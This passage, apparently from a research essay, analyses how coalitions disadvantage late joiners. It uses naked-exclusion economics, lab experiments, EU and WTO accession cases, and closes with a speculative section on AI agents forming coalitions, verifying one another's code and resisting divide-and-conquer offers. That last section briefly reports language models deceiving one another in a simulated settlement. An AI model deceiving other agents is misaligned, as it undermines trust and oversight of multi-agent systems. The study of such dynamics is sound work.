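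To test the claim that late joiners lose, the experiment would also need a third agent that starts bargaining after the other two have merged. With the payoffs of the running example, P = 34 and o = 4, this agent could get anywhere from 4, which it keeps if it refuses to join, to 16, which it would get if all three bargained at once. The equal split predicts 9. The same agents would have to play both versions of the game, because a language model that bargains badly might accept less than 16 even in simultaneous talks.

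## Whether the agents left out can act together

In the running example, C has no other outsider to cooperate with once A and B have merged. With four or more agents, there may be several outsiders, and they can defend themselves by refusing the coalition's terms together or by merging into a rival coalition. Both are harder if the coalition approaches the outsiders one at a time, because each must then answer before it knows what the others will do.

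Economists have studied this problem in markets where a seller offers exclusive contracts, under which a buyer promises not to buy from anyone else.

### Why one buyer is too expensive

Suppose an established seller, the incumbent, faces a rival with lower costs. If the rival enters the market, the price falls to the incumbent's cost and the incumbent earns nothing. The incumbent could keep the rival out by paying a buyer to sign an exclusive contract, and then charge a monopoly price.

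An incumbent cannot profitably pay a single buyer to sign an exclusive contract, as the lecture slides *Exclusive Dealing* (Collard-Wexler, 2016) show. At the monopoly price, the buyer pays the incumbent more for what it still buys, but it also buys less, and nobody gains from the purchases it gives up. The buyer therefore loses more than the incumbent earns, so the incumbent cannot afford to compensate it. Chicago school lawyers and economists used this argument to claim that companies do not use exclusive contracts merely to shut out rivals.

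Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley found a way around the argument in 1991, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended their work in 2000. If the rival must pay a fixed cost to enter and needs several buyers to cover it, each buyer that signs makes entry less likely. This harms the buyers that have not signed, and the incumbent does not have to compensate them for it. Economists call this naked exclusion because the contracts' only purpose is to keep the rival out.

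### Two signatures for almost nothing

In an example with three buyers, each buyer loses 9 if it has to pay the monopoly price, either because it has signed or because the rival has stayed out. The incumbent gains 7 from each buyer that pays this price, or 21 from all three. The rival needs at least two buyers that haven't signed, so it stays out if two sign.

The incumbent approaches the buyers in turn, and each knows how the earlier ones answered. To find out what they will do, start with the last:

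1. **The third buyer.** If both of the others have signed, the rival is already out, so the third buyer signs for almost nothing. If only one has signed, the third buyer's answer decides whether the rival enters, so it asks for 9. The incumbent pays, because the second signature raises its gain from 7 to 21. If nobody has signed, the incumbent makes no serious offer, because a single signature would cost 9 and bring in 7.
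2. **The second buyer.** If the first buyer has signed, the second knows that the incumbent will pay the third 9 if necessary. It will lose 9 whatever it does, so it signs for almost nothing. If the first buyer has refused, the second can bring the rival in by refusing too, so it asks for 9.
3. **The first buyer.** If it refuses, the incumbent will pay the other two 9 each, spend 18 and keep 3. The first buyer would then lose 9 with no compensation, so it also signs for almost nothing.

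The incumbent keeps nearly all of the 21, and the buyers together lose 27. Because the buyers know the incumbent would be willing to pay the 18, it never has to. Collard-Wexler's example has the same structure, with a loss of 12 and a profit of 9 per buyer, and the first two buyers sign for a penny each.

The first buyer has no power because its refusal doesn't stop the incumbent. If the incumbent's total gain were 15, or 5 per buyer, it could no longer afford to pay 18 after a refusal, so the first buyer could ask for 9. The second would still sign for almost nothing, because if it refused, the incumbent would pay the third 9 to raise its gain from 5 to 15. If the total gain were below 13.5, paying the third buyer 9 would not be worthwhile, and the rival would enter.

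The way the incumbent makes its offers also matters:

| Offers | What the incumbent pays to keep the rival out | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The same offer to all three at once | Between 0 and 7 each, but only if the buyers expect one another to sign | Up to 21 |
| Different offers at once | 18 to be certain of success | 3 |
| Offers in turn | Almost nothing | Almost 21 |

In the first row, no buyer wants to be the only one to refuse or the only one to sign, so all may sign or all may refuse, depending on what each expects the others to do. In the second row, the incumbent pays two buyers in full and leaves the third to suffer the result. This is a divide-and-conquer offer, which pays some members of a group to act against the interests of the rest.

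If all the buyers can act together, they are safe, because the incumbent would have to pay them 27 for something worth 21. If only two of them agree to act together, those two lose nothing, because the incumbent must either pay them 18 or leave them alone. But the first buyer, who is outside the pair, still loses 9, because the incumbent would buy the pair's signatures if the first buyer refused. A partial alliance can therefore shift the harm to whoever is left out of it.

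Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), replying to Segal and Whinston in *Naked Exclusion*, stress that exclusionary contracts are normally too expensive and that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions. One condition is that a firm must reach a certain size to operate at all. The equivalent condition for mergers is that outsiders must need one another. If C could do just as well alone as in a rival coalition with D, the first coalition could not hurt C by recruiting D, unless D made that coalition a more dangerous opponent.

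### What buyers do in the laboratory

In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) tested these predictions on 198 students in Copenhagen. Each game had one incumbent and two buyers, and one signature was enough to keep the rival out. The payoffs included the rival's effect, so no participant played the rival. If both buyers refused, each earned 500 points and the incumbent earned 50. If at least one signed, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment it had accepted, and the incumbent earned 500 minus what it had paid.

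Exclusion therefore lowered each buyer's payoff by 335 and raised the incumbent's by 450, enough to compensate one buyer but not both. The students kept the same role for twenty rounds but played against different opponents, and the instructions never mentioned a rival or a market.

| Offers | How often the incumbent kept the rival out | Average payments when it did | Incumbent's average earnings | Two buyers' average earnings together |
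|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Different offers at once | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| In turn, second buyer sees the first offer | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| In turn, first offer stays secret | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

Making offers in turn worked significantly better for the incumbent than making them all at once. In theory, though, the incumbent should have succeeded every time, for no more than 1 point. The published version, *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2014), also reports that exclusion is more frequent when the incumbent makes offers in turn, and that it comes at a substantial cost.

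Most of that money went to the first buyer. Incumbents offered it 182 points on average when offers were public, and 61% of first buyers signed. When the first buyer signed, the payments came to about 213 points, but incumbents offered nearly all second buyers 35 points or less. The early signer recovered more than half of its 335-point loss, and the other buyer recovered almost none.

First buyers almost never accepted less than 35 points. Boone and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, in which people often reject a small share of some money even though refusing leaves them with nothing. Refusing also worked better than the theory predicts, because the incumbent then secured the second signature only 51% of the time. It sometimes offered too little, and a quarter of second buyers refused even when the offer exceeded their loss. First buyers that refused therefore earned about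 329 points on average, 164 more than a buyer that got no payment and faced a monopoly, so first buyers had good reason to reject offers much below 164.

An equal split of the gain, the rule in the running example, comes close to the actual offers to the first buyer but overestimates those to the second buyer after a refusal. Boone and colleagues calculate that if the incumbent and each buyer split whatever they can gain by agreeing, the first buyer should get 196 points. After a refusal, the same rule predicts an offer of about 392 to the second buyer, but incumbents offered about 277.

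When incumbents could make different offers to the two buyers at the same time, only 27% of their pairs of offers were divide-and-conquer, meaning they gave one buyer enough to cover its loss and the other almost nothing. These pairs earned the incumbent 119 points on average, while other pairs earned 183. Two moderate offers often worked because the buyers failed to refuse together.

Experience may also protect buyers. In earlier sessions, the same students first played a game with identical offers, in which buyers can do well by refusing together, and then one with sequential offers. Sequential offers raised exclusion only when the first offer stayed secret. Boone and colleagues suggest that buyers who had done relatively well in the first game expected to do as well in the second. They treat their newer experiment as superseding the earlier one, but the two together leave some doubt about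 how much sequential offers raise exclusion among people who already know each other's habits.

Boone and colleagues think competition authorities should be on high alert when a company offers exclusive contracts to buyers in sequence. An exclusive contract can have a legitimate purpose, such as protecting an investment, but they see no legitimate reason to stagger the offers. Evidence from real markets on whether exclusive contracts hurt consumers is mixed. Some of the beer industry studies they cite found harm, and others found benefits.

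### Talking, and knowing what others were offered

Students in the Copenhagen experiment could not talk to each other. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, let buyers exchange messages in a similar game where the incumbent made offers to both buyers at once. When the incumbent had to offer both buyers the same terms, communication made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When the incumbent could offer them different terms, it responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was more likely than with identical terms.

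This fits the theory. Buyers who can talk can agree to refuse two equally poor offers, but talk alone gives a buyer no reason to refuse a payment larger than its loss. Genicot and Ray's agents likewise lose even though they never fail to coordinate. Outsiders need binding promises to resist payments larger than their losses.

Sometimes people resist even without such promises. *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports an experiment in which a leader could take money from one participant, the victim, and share it with another, the beneficiary. Resistance succeeded only if the two acted together, although the beneficiary profited from the theft. They did so 15% of the time when they could send only restricted messages and 58% of the time when they could write freely. *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication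 and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2014) reports that repeated play was far from enough to deter leaders, and that communication among subordinates was critical.

It is less clear whether outsiders need to know what the others were offered. In their 2007 working paper *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier found that secret offers reduce the incumbent's power to exclude profitably. In *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (2016), Miklós-Thal and Shaffer similarly show in theory that the divide-and-conquer strategy fails when buyers cannot see one another's offers and hold certain beliefs about them, such as assuming after a surprising offer that the other offers haven't changed. But Boone and colleagues also ran sessions with simultaneous secret offers, and found no significant difference in exclusion from the sessions with public offers.

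Boone and colleagues cite an experiment by Smith, who found that exclusion was more likely when the incumbent needed fewer buyers to sign. A coalition that can become dominant by recruiting two of ten outsiders is therefore harder to resist than one that needs eight.

### Fishing rights and entry into the European Communities

States that join an international organization late are a useful comparison because they usually have years to talk to one another. On 30 June 1970, the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, opened entry talks with Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway. On the same day, the six existing members agreed on the principles of a common fisheries policy, and they adopted the rules that October. Boats from any member could fish in every other member's waters, except that for up to five years a country could reserve some inshore fishing within three miles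 of its coast for local people.

The four applicants had richer fishing grounds than the six. Applicants had to accept the Communities' existing laws and could negotiate mainly over how quickly to apply them. By agreeing on the policy first, the six made equal access the starting point of the talks, so the applicants had to ask for exceptions.

The applicants won some concessions on fishing. The accession treaty of January 1972 let countries reserve a belt of six miles, and twelve miles in some areas, for boats that traditionally fished there, until the end of 1982. The enlarged Communities then kept coastal limits of up to twelve miles in their 1983 agreement. But the applicants negotiated separately and did not hold out together to the end. Britain, Ireland and Denmark agreed to fishing terms in December 1971, while Norway kept negotiating until January. The Norwegian fisheries minister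 resigned over the result, and in September 1972 about 53.5% of Norwegian voters rejected membership.

Fishing was one of several reasons for the vote, along with farming and national independence. Norway went without the benefits of full membership, but it signed a free trade agreement with the Communities in 1973 and kept control of its waters, which it extended to 200 miles in 1977.

The case differs from the harsh versions of the running example, in which the first merger leaves C worse off if it stays out. The six did not take fish from Norway by adopting the policy, because equal access covered only members' waters. They made the terms of joining worse, and Norway could refuse because staying out was tolerable. The late joiners bore the burden of a rule they had no part in making, but this does not show that they were exploited in the strong sense.

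Britain, Denmark and Norway had already founded a rival coalition, the European Free Trade Association, in 1960 with Austria, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland, partly in response to the Communities. Britain and Denmark applied to join the Communities the next year, and Norway followed in 1962. France blocked Britain's entry in 1963 and 1967, but in 1973 Britain and Denmark left the association for the Communities. The outsiders had noticed the first coalition and had time to respond, but their own coalition was weaker because its largest member wanted to join the Communities.

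The entrants seem to have judged membership worthwhile despite its drawbacks. In a 1975 referendum, about two thirds of British voters chose to stay, and Ireland gained access to a large market and to generous farm subsidies. Greenland was an exception. It had entered as part of Denmark although most of its voters opposed this, and it left in 1985 after gaining home rule, largely over fishing. Nobody can observe the terms that all ten countries would have agreed on if they had bargained together from the start, so the size of any weak exploitation is unknown.

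### Joining the World Trade Organization late

The World Trade Organization began in 1995, and nearly all the countries that had signed the earlier world trade agreement became founding members. Every later applicant joins "on terms to be agreed". Any member may join the group that examines the application and ask the applicant to lower its tariffs on goods the member exports. The best terms any member obtains then apply to all members. The applicant cannot ask for equivalent cuts in return.

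Bound tariffs, the highest rates that a country promises not to exceed, are one way to compare the results. China, which joined in December 2001 after fifteen years of talks, bound its tariffs at an average of about 10%. India and Brazil, both founding members, have averages of about 50% and 31%. China also accepted obligations that WTO rules did not impose on other members generally. For twelve years, other members could restrict imports of particular Chinese products under a looser test than usual. China gave up export taxes on all but 84 products, though the general rules do not prohibit such taxes.

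The tariff gap overstates the burden. Countries often charge less than their bound rates, and tariff cuts usually benefit a country's own consumers, so a promise to keep tariffs low may not be a sacrifice. The special restrictions on Chinese exports are a clearer example of worse terms.

China still joined willingly and gained a great deal. Its share of world goods exports rose from about 4% in 2001 to about 14% in 2015, although some of this growth would probably have happened without membership. In the running example, C may likewise end up above 10 but below 16.

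Each new member also gains a say over the next applicant. Georgia joined the World Trade Organization in 2000 and held up Russia's entry until 2011, when the two countries agreed on how to monitor trade across their disputed border. An applicant in a long queue therefore has a reason to settle before its neighbours do, even if all the applicants would do better by holding out together.

The poorest countries found a partial remedy. In 2002, WTO members adopted guidelines to ease the entry of the least developed countries, and in 2012 they added limits on the tariff cuts that members should ask of them. Least developed countries that were already members could press for better terms for those still outside. Outsiders may therefore benefit from having an ally inside the coalition, as long as that ally does not profit from their weakness.

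### When outsider AI agents could form a rival coalition

A rival coalition can undo the harm of the first merger completely. Take the contest with fixed resources, with four equal agents and m = 2, so that a party with twice the resources is four times as likely to win. A and B merge first. Their own resources and the others' responses then determine each agent's chance of winning, or its share of a coalition's chance:

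| Grouping | A and B together | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| A and B merged, C and D separate | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| A and B merged, C and D merged | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| A, B and D merged, C separate | 90%, shared with D | 10% | – |

By merging, C and D get back everything they had lost. But D could instead join A and B. A and B would have 50% between them against a united C and D, and the three would have 90% together if D joined them, so A and B can offer D up to 40%. C would be left with 10% in that case, so it can also offer D up to 40%, out of the 50% that C and D would have together. If both sides bid, D gets 40% whichever it joins, and C gets 10%. C gets its original 25% only if D turns down a better offer or the two made a binding agreement before the bidding began.

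The outsiders first have to notice the merger, which may be complete before they know talks have begun. Security hardware that proves which code a machine is running could help if agents sent one another such proofs at short intervals. If the merging agents replaced their programs, the others would then see a missing or changed proof. The proofs would not reveal an agreement to act together that left the programs unchanged.

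The outsiders also need enough time to respond, given how fast the first coalition moves. AI agents that talk quickly gain nothing if the coalition makes its offers just as quickly and demands immediate answers. Any humans among the outsiders would be at a particular disadvantage. A useful rule would keep every offer open until all the outsiders had received theirs. In the three-buyer case, this would make the sequential offers simultaneous, and the amount the incumbent must pay to be certain of success would rise from almost nothing to 18. The incumbent could still succeed for less if the buyers expected one another to sign.

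Trust among the outsiders is probably the hardest condition to meet. If agents with readable goals merge first, as Ngo expects, the agents left out will have the most trouble checking each other's goals. But they can refuse together without fully merging. Each needs only to show that it will not sign, which is easier to check than what it values.

If buyers could read each other's programs, they could make such a promise conditional. Each buyer could run a program that refuses if at least one other buyer runs the same program, and otherwise accepts. Two buyers with this program would keep the rival in the market, and neither would risk refusing alone. The promise must also survive a bribe. If the third buyer has already signed, a second signature is worth 14 to the incumbent, so it can offer one of the two up to 14 to break the promise, while breaking it costs that buyer 9. If all three have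 promised to refuse, the incumbent must bribe two at once and can offer each at most 10.5. A promise among all three is therefore harder to break with bribes, but the buyers must still be unable to rewrite their programs when the bribe arrives.

Outsiders that can only talk would have to rely on the same kind of loyalty that Cason and Mui's students showed when they resisted together. Talking may help language models less, given how often they deceived one another in the simulated settlement. If agents trained in the same way do trust one another more easily, that trust could help outsiders when most of them are copies of one system, but hurt them when the first coalition is made up of copies.
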